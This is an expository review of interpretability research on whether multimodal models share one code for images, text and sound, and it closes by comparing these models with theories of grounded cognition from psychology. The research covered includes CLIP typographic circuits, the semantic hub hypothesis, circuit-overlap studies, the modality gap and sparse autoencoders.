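The encoder also seems to have some components that specialise in reading. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads add information from written words to the position that summarises the image, and they defended CLIP against typographic attacks by switching off selected heads. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022, cited in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, 2026) had earlier separated CLIP's processing of words from its processing of visual content. These findings are compatible with a shared code, because separate routes can lead to the same neurons, but they are evidence against the idea that the encoder treats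 written words and objects alike from the start.

### A language model that learned from text alone

CLIP is trained to match images with text, so it cannot show whether a common code would form without that training. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a model that combined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with BEIT, a vision encoder trained only on images. A single linear layer, trained on images with captions, connected the two. GPT-J stayed frozen while that layer was trained, so any GPT-J neuron that responded to a picture of a horse had learned its weights from text.

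The linear layer can only rotate, stretch and mix BEIT's features, but it could still have translated each image patch into a vector close to a suitable word. To check, the researchers found the five words nearest to each of the 196 vectors that GPT-J received for an image, and used CLIP to score how well these words fitted the image. Over 1,000 images, the average score was 19.2, the same as for random vectors, while GPT-J's finished captions scored 23.6. The researchers concluded that the translation into words happens inside the language model. The low score does not show that the vectors lack visual information, just as a low score from the logit lens would not.

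To find the neurons responsible, Schwettmann and colleagues scored each neuron's contribution to the first noun in a caption:

g = Z · (∂y/∂Z)

Here Z is the neuron's activity before the nonlinear step at an image position, and y is the model's score for the noun. If Z is 2 and each extra unit raises the noun's score by 0.3, then g is 0.6. To find which words each high-scoring neuron makes more likely, the researchers then converted the vector it adds to the residual stream into scores for words. One neuron in layer 12 responded most strongly to areas of water in an image and raised the scores of words such as "swimming", "fishes" and "water". Another, in layer 14, responded to horses and raised the scores of "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

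Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28 layers. For 12 kinds of object, the image areas that activated these neurons matched the object's outline better than the areas that activated random neurons in the same layers. Only half of the high-scoring neurons favoured mostly recognisable English words, so not all of them were easy to interpret.

The causal test switched off neurons in order of their scores. Switching off 6,400 of them, about 1.4 per cent of the neurons of this kind in GPT-J, lowered the probability of the caption's noun by 80 per cent on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. Switching off the selected neurons also changed the content of the captions.

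This is stronger evidence than the Spider-Man neuron in one respect, because the neurons write into a text model's own code and the caption depends on them. But the researchers selected neurons for their influence on a particular noun, so some effect was to be expected. The experiments covered a single model and tested how the neurons respond to images and which words they make more likely. A fully shared code would also require a sentence about horses to activate the same neurons, which the experiments did not test.

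A year later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that some features in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to both text and images. They trained sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features, on the model's middle layer using only text. Even so, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active when the model received a picture of the bridge. This shows that a direction found without any images can also represent what is in one. It does not show that the model's code formed from text alone, because Claude 3 Sonnet itself accepts images. Templeton and colleagues presented this feature and three others as examples with clear interpretations, not as a representative sample.

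### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) turned such observations into a general claim about language models in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They propose that early layers convert different types of data into a shared space, middle layers compute in this space, and the last layers convert the result into the form the output requires. The types of data include languages, computer code, arithmetic, images and sound. The hypothesis is named after a theory of the human brain in which a central hub combines information from regions that serve different senses.

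A model could instead keep a separate part of its representation space for each type of data. To distinguish these possibilities, Wu and colleagues tested whether

sim(h(image), h(its caption)) > sim(h(image), h(another caption))

where h is the representation at a given layer and sim is cosine similarity. They used a relative test because absolute similarities between vectors with thousands of dimensions are hard to interpret.

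Matching inputs had more similar representations than unrelated ones, most clearly across languages. In a test of 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations had similarities above 0.8 in some middle layers, where the gap between translations and unrelated sentences was also largest. In a test of 1,000 photographs with captions, matching pairs were more similar than mismatched pairs by only a few hundredths, both in LLaVA and in Chameleon, which was trained on images and text together. The difference between matching and mismatched pairs of recordings and labels was similarly small in SALMONN, which takes sound and text as input.

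The second part of the hypothesis is that the dominant language in a model's training data anchors the shared space. Wu and colleagues used the logit lens to see which words the middle layers were closest to. From about layer 17 to layer 31, Llama-3's representations of Chinese text were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, intermediate representations of English text were closer to Chinese words than to English ones. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture, had no clear intermediate language, but translations were still similar in its middle layers, so a shared space does not have to resemble any one language.

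The same method gave readable results for code. After a comma in a Python list, the representations in Llama-2's middle layers were close to the word "and", which would continue a list in ordinary English, and only the last layers favoured the next item. In function calls, the middle-layer representations tended to be closer to a word for the argument's general role, such as "end", than to the expression the programmer had written.

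The readings were weaker for images. When LLaVA received a plain red, green, blue or black image, the nearest word in its vocabulary was the correct colour for at most slightly more than 20 per cent of patches. In photographs, the names of the objects shown in a patch scored higher than random names. In Chameleon, this difference appeared in only one layer and was not statistically significant.

### Changing one kind of input with another

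Similarity alone cannot show that a model uses the shared space, so Wu and colleagues also changed the model's activity in that space, using vectors derived from English words, while the model processed input other than English.

| Input | Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Spanish texts | Llama-3 | Add "Good" minus "Bad" | Average sentiment rose from 0.143 to 0.159 |
| 1,000 Chinese texts | Llama-3 | Add "Good" minus "Bad" | Average sentiment rose from 0.178 to 0.179 |
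| 159 Python calls | Llama-2 | Add "start" minus "end" | Up to 67% gained the intended extra argument |
| 846 sums | Llama-2 and Llama-3 | Shift a number to one smaller | Up to more than 90% changed correctly |
| 48 two-colour images | Chameleon | Replace one colour with the word vector for another | Up to more than 80% of answers changed correctly |
| 1,000 animal sounds | SALMONN | Add another animal's name minus the original | Answers about mammals shifted in the intended direction |

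The arithmetic result is the most convincing of the text results because the model had to do more than change one word. In the sum "4=1+3", the researchers shifted the model from "three" towards "two". The model then wrote "4=1+2+1", adding the final 1 to keep the sum correct, so later steps were taking the changed number into account.

The sentiment results were much weaker. The changes were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and for Chinese, adding a vector made from Chinese words for "good" and "bad" lowered the sentiment instead of raising it. For animal sounds, the model had to judge whether the animal was a mammal, so repeating the inserted name would not have answered the question. The probability of "yes" moved as predicted in both directions, but on average it stayed above one half.

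In the image experiment, the researchers asked Chameleon to name the two colours in a picture after changing the patches of only one of them. An answer counted as correct only if it named both the new colour and the untouched one. This requirement made it unlikely that the inserted word was just making the model repeat itself. Chameleon could not answer harder questions, such as where the colours were relative to each other, even when no patches were changed.

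Wu and colleagues concluded that the model actively uses the shared space. However, their image experiment completely replaced the visual representation, from the chosen layer to the last, with a vector made from words. It therefore shows only that later layers can take a colour from such a vector at an image position, not that an unaltered red patch produces a similar vector. That is particularly uncertain for Chameleon, whose image representations had shown little resemblance to the matching words. A related objection is that the experiment amounts to giving the model half an image and half a text. Wu and colleagues reply that Chameleon never encounters half-images in training, and that they held the inserted vector constant when it would normally change from layer to layer.

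### A closer test with sound

The cosine similarity of whole vectors is a poor measure of whether modalities share a code. Suppose the first number in a vector is large for every input and the other two stand for "dog" and "cat". The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) then have a similarity of 0.9999, although they represent different animals. Conversely, if audio and text vectors each have a large component that the other lacks, two vectors that both represent "dog" can have a similarity close to zero. The small differences that Wu and colleagues found for images and sound are therefore neither strong evidence for a shared code nor evidence against one.

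Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, measured this problem in three models that take sound and text. They compared recordings with written descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry", using labels for emotions, animal sounds, speakers' gender and spoken languages. Whether a recording matched the description explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in cosine similarity for emotion, gender and language, and at most 9.7 per cent for animals. Most of the remaining variation arose because some labels were similar to everything.

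They then looked for individual neurons that were specific to each label. For a label such as "angry", they computed

distinctiveness = average activity for "angry" − average activity for the other labels

once for recordings and once for descriptions. They took the 100 or 200 most distinctive neurons from each list and kept those that appeared in both. Matching labels shared far more neurons than mismatched labels did. Sharing was still partial. In one of the models, the overlap amounted to only about a fifth of each list.

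Lin and colleagues tested these neurons by shifting them towards a different label while a recording played, using a direction computed from text alone. This made the target answer significantly more common than shifting random sets of neurons did for 42 of 72 combinations of model and label. Shifting the neurons for "happy" could make Qwen2.5-Omni describe every silent recording as happy, compared with 20 per cent of them without the shift and 45 per cent with the most effective random set.

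In ten of twelve cases, switching off the neurons for all the labels in a task also damaged that task before the others. In Qwen2.5-Omni, for instance, accuracy on emotions began to fall after Lin and colleagues switched off about 1,600 neurons, while accuracy on the other tasks held steady until about 72,000. They measured the damage on questions about recordings, so the result shows that recognising sounds depends on these neurons, but not whether understanding text does too.

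The shift worked for 18 of 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni and 17 in Audio Flamingo 3, but for only 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Training on sound and text had updated the language models inside the first two, while DeSTA2.5-Audio's language model had stayed frozen. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a transcript of any speech, which could reveal the spoken language regardless of any shift in the shared neurons. Transcripts cannot explain its weak results for animal sounds, which almost never have one.

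### Eyes in text, code and characters

Models can also use the same features for forms of text that have almost no symbols in common. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) of Anthropic studied faces in ASCII art, which builds pictures from typed characters, and in SVG, a code that describes pictures as shapes with coordinates. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature was active for the "@" used as an eye, the SVG circle used as an eye, and descriptions of eyes in several languages. The researchers had removed all comments that might reveal what the drawings showed. They found similar features for mouths, ears and whole animals in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

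These features depend on context. An "@" activated the eye feature when it followed two lines that outlined the top of a head, but not on its own. In SVG, a small circle activated the eye feature only after a larger one had established the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the parts that gave this context, the activity disappeared. When they moved the lines for the mouth away from those for the eyes in one drawing of a dog, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar.

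Some features could also change a drawing. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make a picture similar to an SVG smiley while they reduced a feature that is normally active before the word "smile". With a moderate reduction the new face had a straight mouth, and with a larger one it frowned. Reducing the same feature also produced a frown in ASCII art. Increasing a feature for "cat" added ears and whiskers. Features that predict a word worked better for changing drawings than features that only respond to the thing the word describes.

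These experiments show that a model can reach the same feature from strings that look entirely different, after combining several parts into a whole. All of the inputs are text, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about photographs. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar do not know which computations connect the strings to the feature. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

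### What the view predicts

If the view is right, the representations of an image and a matching text should differ most in the early layers, where the model still processes surface form, and become more similar in the middle layers. A probe trained to find "square" in text at those middle layers should also work on images. The representations may separate again near the end if the model has to produce different kinds of output. The view requires the shared part of the representations to contain what later layers need for general knowledge and reasoning, but the rest can differ, because a model may also store information such as an object's exact position or a speaker's pitch.

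The view also predicts that a change defined in one modality will have the corresponding effect in another. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors from text-only language models and added them to multimodal models built on those language models. The largest gains were 7.3 per cent on questions about spatial relationships in images and 3.3 per cent on counting. A text vector for spatial relationships would be unlikely to help if the model represented positions in images in an unrelated way. However, the vector could also help by making the model give more weight to position in general, without matching the code for any particular arrangement.

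A more demanding prediction is that something learned from one modality will work in another without further training. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tested this in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* using task vectors. A task vector is the activity that results when a model infers a task, such as naming a country's capital, from examples or instructions. They found that a vector derived from text could make a model perform the same task on an image, and that this worked better than putting the full task description in the prompt. Vectors from a language model also worked in the vision-language model built from it.

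These vectors represent what to do with an input, so they are weaker evidence about how the model represents the input itself. A model could have one representation of "name the capital" and still represent a picture of a flag differently from the name of the country. A direct test would be to teach a model a new fact in text, such as a bridge's closure, and then show it a photograph of the bridge. If the code is fully shared, the model should be able to say that the bridge has closed without any training on pictures of it. If it can name the bridge but not recall the fact, either the shared representation forms too late for the layers that look up facts to use it, or those layers depend on something that only text provides.

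## The view that each modality keeps its own machinery

According to the opposing view, a vision-language model processes pictures and text with largely separate components. The modalities would then share little, perhaps only a common format near the end of the computation, where the model has to produce words for either kind of input.

Similar representations across modalities are weak evidence against this view. Two attention heads in different layers can add the same direction to the residual stream, so a picture of a red square and the words "a red square" could produce similar vectors through different components. To test the view, researchers have to identify the components that produce these representations in each modality and compare them.

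### One task, two circuits

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for five tasks, each with a picture version and a text version. The tasks are counting objects, doing arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. In the counting task, the model is given either a list of words, such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree", or a picture of objects, and must say how many there are of one kind.

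The researchers tested Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, and Pixtral and Gemma 3 with 12 billion each. Accuracy was higher on text than on pictures in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Gemma 3, for instance, named the right colour for 76.1 per cent of the text prompts and 46.0 per cent of the pictures.

A circuit in this study is a set of attention heads and feedforward neurons, each at a particular position in the sequence. Patching every component separately would take too long, so Nikankin and colleagues estimated the effects. They paired each prompt with a second one that had a different answer, and computed D, the model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. The estimated importance of a component u is

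E(u) = |(a₂(u) − a₁(u)) · g(u)|

where a₁ and a₂ are the component's activities on the two prompts, and g is the change in D per unit of activity, averaged over five steps between the two inputs. If the activity rises from 2 to 5 and each unit lowers D by 0.1, the importance is 0.3.

To check a circuit, the researchers left its components at their normal activity and gave all the others their activity from the second prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

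F = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

where D_full comes from the intact model and D_none from a run with every component replaced. If D is 4 in the intact model, −4 with everything replaced and 2.4 with only the circuit intact, F is 6.4/8, or 0.8. For each model, task and modality, the researchers took the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8. On average, these circuits contained 7 per cent of the model's components for text and 15 per cent for pictures, which take up more tokens.

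The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 components each, with 30 in common, have an overlap of 30/170, or about 0.18. Nikankin and colleagues adjusted the scale so that random circuits of the same sizes score 0 and identical circuits score 1.

On average, the text and picture circuits shared only 18 per cent of their components. At the data positions, which hold the picture or the equivalent text, the adjusted overlap was close to zero, even though the researchers counted any head or neuron that appeared in both circuits there, regardless of its exact position. The adjusted overlap averaged 12 per cent at the query positions, which hold the question, and 38 per cent at the last position, where the model generates its answer. The query figure is the most surprising, because the question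 is worded almost identically in both versions.

Overlap was low both in Qwen2-VL, whose language model started from one trained on text, and in Gemma 3, whose language model's original training included images. The separation therefore does not come only from attaching an encoder to a finished language model.

However, the exact percentages depend on the method. If several heads can do the same job, small differences in their estimated importance may decide which ones are included in the circuit. Two differently worded text versions of a task might also have circuits that overlap only partly. Measuring that overlap would show how much of the separation is due to modality.

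### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the different components in the text and picture circuits do different jobs. For a text prompt, they kept the text circuit at the data positions and the last position, but used the picture circuit's components at the query positions. They made the reverse swap for picture prompts, and repeated the test for the data positions and for the last position. The swap changes only which components keep working normally, and doesn't copy any activity between pictures and text.

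Exchanging the query or answer components had little effect on faithfulness, but exchanging the data components reduced it to the level found with randomly chosen components.

The components that process the question about a picture can therefore also process the question about a text, even though the search ranked other components higher for text. Nikankin and colleagues call this redundancy, and it means that the 12 per cent overlap makes the modalities look more separate at the query positions than they are. At the data positions, both the components and their functions differ between modalities.

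### Moving late representations back

Nikankin and colleagues next compared the representations at the data positions. For each image token, they found the most similar token in the matching text prompt at the same layer. This similarity rose with depth, but it became high only after much of the information had moved to later positions.

They then tried to make the more text-like representations available earlier, using a method called back-patching. They first run the model on the prompt as usual and record the image-token vectors from a late layer. In a second run, they insert these vectors at an earlier layer and let the model continue from there. For counting in Gemma 3, moving vectors from around layer 36 to around layer 5 worked best.

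Back-patching required no training and raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32 per cent of the gap between pictures and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 points for judging sentiment in Pixtral, and the last of these accounts for about a quarter of the total. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, so some of the gains may come from the search itself.

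Back-patching could also help only because it gives the image tokens more processing. To check this, the researchers back-patched the text prompts too, which helped less than back-patching the image tokens in about 79 per cent of cases. That control is weak where text accuracy was already close to its maximum. Qwen2-VL got 99.2 per cent of the text sums right, so it could improve by at most 0.8 points. Repeating the back-patching usually lowered accuracy, which counts against the idea that more processing always helps.

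The gains are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the separate-machinery view. If early layers could use image representations only in a special visual format, inserting representations that are more like text should have made the answers worse. Part of the accuracy gap may instead come from image representations reaching a useful format late, a problem that also affects the recognition of people and landmarks.

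### The modality gap

Before anyone compared these circuits, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, had found the modality gap, the separation of image and text vectors in contrastive models such as CLIP. They measured it as the difference between the two averages,

Δ = (1/n) · Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/n) · Σᵢ yᵢ

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the vectors for image i and its caption, each with a length of 1. In CLIP, the length of Δ was 0.82. The team found similar gaps in models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

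One explanation for the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors starts with the encoders' random initial weights. A deep network with random weights produces vectors that all point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for two different inputs was 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, so the vectors from CLIP's two encoders are already separated before training.

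Contrastive training then preserves the separation. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's two sets of vectors closer together, the loss rose at the model's final temperature of 0.01, but at higher temperatures closing the gap lowered the loss. They also trained a model that started with almost no gap, and the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. With an ordinary random start, it grew from 1.19 to 1.30.

Other researchers have proposed different causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists insufficient training, mismatched pairs and an imbalance between the information in images and in captions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained after training in an idealised experiment without several of the suspected causes, and proposes calling it the "contrastive gap".

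Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, removed the difference in modality by training two image encoders, with identical starting weights, on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a low temperature, the two sets of vectors overlapped at the start but separated as soon as training began. They attribute this to the loss, which compares each item only with items from the other encoder, so an encoder can become less similar to the wrong partners by moving away from the other encoder's whole set. Adding wrong partners from the same encoder shrank the gap. Fine-tuning CLIP with this change also improved its image classification on all four benchmarks they used.

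Since a gap can form between two encoders that both process digits, it is poor evidence that a model represents pictured and written things differently. Nor does it have to prevent sharing. Suppose that the first two numbers in a vector stand for "dog" and "cat", and the third is 1 for every image and −1 for every text:

| Input | Vector | Cosine similarity to the dog picture |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a dog | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
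| Picture of a cat | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| The word "dog" | (1, 0, −1) | 0 |
| The word "cat" | (0, 1, −1) | −0.5 |

The dog picture is closer to the cat picture than to either word, so the modalities are clearly separate. But of the two words, "dog" is still the better match, and a probe that reads the first number detects dogs in both modalities. More generally, let an image vector be c + a and a text vector c′ + b, where c and c′ represent content, and a and b are constant offsets perpendicular to all content. Then

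(c + a) · (c′ + b) = c · c′ + a · b

The last term is the same for every pair, so it doesn't change the ranking of captions or the contrastive loss. It can still affect a later nonlinear layer, for example by pushing a neuron's total input below zero for only one modality.

In real models, the gap has no simple relation to performance. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that performance rises and falls irregularly as the average image and text vectors move closer together. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no consequence or remedy that holds for every task.

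### Features that respond to one modality

A constant offset would be compatible with a shared set of features, but sparse autoencoders at first seemed to find separate sets. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained them on the outputs of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They gave each feature a modality score,

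M = z_image / (z_image + z_text)

where z_image and z_text are its average activities on images and on text. A score near 1 means that the feature responds only to images, and a score near 0 that it responds only to text. In all four models, features with scores near the two extremes accounted for almost all of the activity. The most active features were also stable when the researchers retrained the autoencoder.

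However, many of these features had directions that were almost useless for telling images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain this by the autoencoder's cut-off, which keeps only the strongest features. If the "dog" direction typically has a strength of 0.6 in images and 0.4 in text, a cut-off of 0.5 makes it look like an image feature, although both modalities contain it. They also found pairs of features, one for images and one for text, with similar directions that were active for matching inputs. For example, a visual feature for surfboards was linked to a group of related text features.

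Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, found by contrast that most features in CLIP were cross-modal. Some of the features that responded mainly to images captured repeating patterns that are hard to describe in words, and some text features captured strong emotion. But Yan and colleagues counted a feature as cross-modal if its score was within one standard deviation of the average. If half of the features scored 0 and half scored 1, the average and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, and every feature would count as cross-modal. The cross-modal majority they found is therefore weak evidence of sharing.

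### The equal-energy reply

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues argued in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (February 2026) that ordinary sparse autoencoders can hide shared features. For example, an autoencoder can rebuild the vector for the dog picture in the table above, (1, 0, 1), either from a feature for "dog" and a feature for "image", or from one feature for "picture of a dog". Both descriptions are exact, but only the first includes a feature that the picture shares with the word "dog".

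To choose between such descriptions, Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a truly shared feature has the same average energy in both modalities, where energy is the square of its activity:

average of z² over images = average of z² over text

They built this assumption into an autoencoder by adding a small reward when an image and its caption have similar feature activations. The reward makes the autoencoder more likely to find shared features, so finding more of them is not by itself evidence that they exist.

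The researchers therefore tested the method on artificial data with known features. When the shared features had the same direction in both modalities, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.29 at recovering the true pattern of activity and the new one scored 0.52, which still leaves much of the pattern unrecovered. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the reward had not created false shared features.

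They then applied both methods to six contrastive models, including two versions of CLIP. The new autoencoder reconstructed the vectors about as accurately as the ordinary one, but most of its features responded to both modalities. A few very active features responded to only one modality and acted much like constant offsets.

The strongest evidence comes from removing the single-modality features. After removal, the image and text vectors almost merged, whereas moving their averages together left them clearly separate. In five of the models, removal lowered the share of images and captions matched correctly by at most about 0.02. In the smaller CLIP model the drop was 0.125, so some of the removed features had helped with matching.

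If the reward is too small, it has almost no effect, and if it is too large, some features become active for every input. Dhimoïla and colleagues studied only models with two separate encoders and left open whether the results apply to models that generate text.

### Tests inside language models

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied a model of that kind, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. They trained sparse autoencoders on five of its layers and asked people to interpret samples of the features using the images and texts that activated them. Image and text features were mostly separate, but the proportion with the same meaning in both modalities increased with depth.

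The team also tried to change what the model described. They subtracted the average image-token vector for one kind of object from the average for another, then added the difference to the image tokens. When they moved a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", for example, the model described a picnic. Differences computed from the corresponding words worked no better than random vectors. A constant offset between image and text vectors cannot explain this failure, because subtracting one text vector from another cancels it.

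Word vectors worked in Wu and colleagues' experiment with Chameleon, but the vectors completely replaced the visual representation. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT resemble text mainly in late layers, when the model no longer relies on them to write a description.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tested whether a link between pictures and words extends to concepts missing from the paired training data. They built a version of LLaVA-1.5 from a language model and an image classifier that had never received text. Both could already handle concepts such as "pizza" and "umbrella", but the researchers removed these concepts from the images and captions used to connect the two models.

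The resulting model named the missing concepts in 21.5 per cent of test images, compared with 87.3 per cent for a model trained on the full data. In a much smaller captioning model, the figures were 1.2 and 84.0 per cent. Connecting the two halves had not given the model a general ability to name whatever the image classifier could recognise. In Schwettmann and colleagues' study, the layer that connected GPT-J to images may likewise have learned common objects one by one from its captioned pictures.

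The test measures naming, which is stricter than recognising visual properties. One model trained without the word "pizza" described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust and a filling, so much information had transferred between the modalities. Most versions of LLaVA also use CLIP's image encoder, which has already learned from captions. Gideoni and colleagues attribute the failures to lasting differences between what images and texts convey. This claim also bears on whether separately trained models converge.

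### Separate components with a common function

If each modality keeps its own machinery, damaging the components that process a picture should leave the same task in text largely intact. A model that learns a concept in one modality should also often need paired examples before it can use the concept in the other, as in Gideoni and colleagues' experiment. Training on both modalities from the start should not remove the separation, and the low overlap in Gemma 3 fits this prediction.

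Much of this is compatible with a shared code at the level of function. For example, one group of neurons might count trees in a picture and another might count the word "tree" in a list, with both adding the same direction for "three" to the residual stream. Researchers would find two mechanisms if they compared the circuits, but one code if they compared the representations. Later layers could use the result the same way in both cases.

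The successful exchange of query components contradicts the strongest version of the separate-machinery view, in which the modalities share nothing until the model produces its answer. The failed exchange of data components is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that the same machinery processes images and text after a few early layers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of the image processing the model completes at the image tokens before the question and answer tokens use the result.

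## The view that using a concept means returning to the senses

The dispute over shared and separate machinery is about how an input becomes usable by later layers. Psychologists have a related dispute about what happens afterwards, when someone thinks about cars with none in sight, for example. According to theories of grounded cognition, such thinking partly re-enacts the sensory, motor and other bodily states the person experienced when dealing with real cars. Opponents hold that people think with amodal representations, whose format is not specific to any sense, and that sensory activity only supports or accompanies the thinking.

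### From a perceived car to the concept of a car

In *Perceptual symbol systems*, Barsalou (1999) starts from the neural activity that underlies perception, whether conscious or unconscious. When someone looks at a car, selective attention picks out one aspect at a time, such as the shape of a wheel, and filters out most of the rest. Memory then keeps a record of the neurons that were active for that aspect. Barsalou calls this record a perceptual symbol. It is modal because it stays in the perceptual system that produced it, and analogical because its structure corresponds at least partly to the original perceptual state.

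Since each symbol records only one component, it can leave other properties unspecified. Barsalou imagines neurons that respond to lines of any length, position or orientation, and others that respond to corners of any angle. Three of each, linked in the right arrangement, would represent triangles in general. Neurons that respond to stripes could likewise represent a tiger without specifying how many stripes it has. This is a reply to the old objection that a mental picture of a tiger must have a definite number of stripes, while the thought of a tiger need not.

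As the person walks round the car, looks under the bonnet and climbs inside, the symbols form a spatially organised frame. The frame keeps the layout, such as where the doors are, separate from the content, such as what a particular door looks like. When the person sees a second car, they remember the first and attend to the same regions, so the symbols for its doors and wheels attach to the same places in the frame. Over time, the frame also comes to include the sound of the engine, the feel of the pedal and mild excitement at the car's power. Barsalou uses the term "simulator" for the frame together with the simulations it can produce, and equates a concept with a simulator.

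Using the concept means running the simulator. Part of the frame becomes active and partly recreates the earlier activity in the sensory and motor systems. The result is always sketchy and sometimes distorted, and it varies with the occasion. It can still do much of what people expect of a concept. An object counts as a car if the simulator can produce a good enough match for it. A simulator can also fill in what a person can't perceive at the moment, such as the rear panel of a computer seen from the front. A diner who wants to hide from someone can simulate holding up a newspaper or a matchbook and find that only the newspaper would cover a face.

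Perception and simulation often work together. For example, when noise covers a speech sound, a listener who knows the word may still hear the missing sound. When input and expectation conflict, perception usually follows the input. A listener who expects to hear that the cowboy climbed into the saddle still hears "jacuzzi" if the speaker says that instead.

InceptionV1's car detector resembles the first half of this process, because it also combines windows and wheels in a spatial arrangement. But activity in that network travels only forwards, so an active car detector cannot switch on the window detectors. The network can therefore recognise a car but cannot re-enact one.

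Barsalou offered the theory as a high-level sketch. It does not specify which features perception supplies, how the brain computes the fit between a simulation and an object, or what controls how concepts combine. Anyone who applies it to a neural network has to supply these details.

### What a convergence zone stores

A simulator needs some way to connect records scattered across the brain. Damasio (1989) had already proposed one in *The Brain Binds Entities and Events by Multiregional Activation from Convergence Zones*. Widely separated regions represent the different properties of an object or event, and in Damasio's account, higher regions called convergence zones connect them. In a passage from the same year that Barsalou quotes, Damasio described these zones as "uninformed as to the content" of what they help to reconstruct. A zone stores the means of reactivating sensory patterns,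 which appear only in the sensory regions.

*The Role of Autobiographical Memory in the Development of a Robot Self* applies the idea to a humanoid robot. It describes how signals from separate sensory and motor areas converge on the zone during learning. During recall, a signal from one modality activates the zone, and the zone's outgoing connections then reactivate the patterns in the other modalities.

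As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a person sees and hears a cat, which produces the pattern (1, 0, 1) in three visual neurons and (0, 1) in two auditory ones. A neuron in the convergence zone strengthens its connections, in both directions, with the three active neurons. Later the person only hears the cat. The auditory pattern (0, 1) activates the zone neuron, which sends a weaker signal back to the visual neurons and produces (0.5, 0, 0.5). In *Antonio Damasio and Siri Hustvedt In Conversation*, published by the magazine Discover, Damasio called the result of such a process "a paler version of the original experience".

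The zone neuron's activity is a single number, and another region that received only this number could not reconstruct what a cat looks like. The strengths of the neuron's outgoing connections match the visual pattern, so they arguably contain a copy of it, but the brain can use that copy only by reactivating the visual neurons. The theory therefore depends on what information other regions can get directly from the zone, which is also what matters when a researcher looks for something similar in a network.

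### Looking again, remembering and using a code

Grounded theories claim that thinking returns to stored sensory states, which is different from sensing the world again. Pecher and Zwaan's *Introduction to Grounding Cognition* describes offline cognition as using sensorimotor functions, decoupled from the immediate environment, to think about other times and places. Comparisons with neural networks often treat the two as the same.

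| Source of the content | In a person | Nearest counterpart in a vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | Looking at the red square again | Re-encoding the image or a crop of it |
| Stored state in a sensory format | Partly reactivating earlier visual activity | Reading the image tokens in a late layer, or using components that learned to process images when the input is text |
| Amodal code | Using a symbol for "red square" with no visual structure | Reading a vector whose format is the same whatever the input |

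A model that improves when it re-encodes a crop of the image has received new information, as a person does by looking again. This improvement is not evidence for grounded cognition, nor does a model that answers well without re-encoding count against it.

Reading the image tokens in later layers is a closer match, but still a loose one, because those tokens represent one picture that is still available. This makes them more like short-term visual memory than a concept. A simulator draws on many past encounters, and a network would have to store the equivalent in its weights. The best test is therefore a prompt without an image. If a question about the colour of lemons activates components that otherwise process yellow things in pictures, the model is doing something like a simulation.

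Most vision-language models can re-enact perceptual states only in part. Signals run from the vision encoder to the language model and never back, so processing text cannot re-enact a state in the encoder. Only the language model's layers, which process both image and text tokens, could support both perception and the use of concepts.

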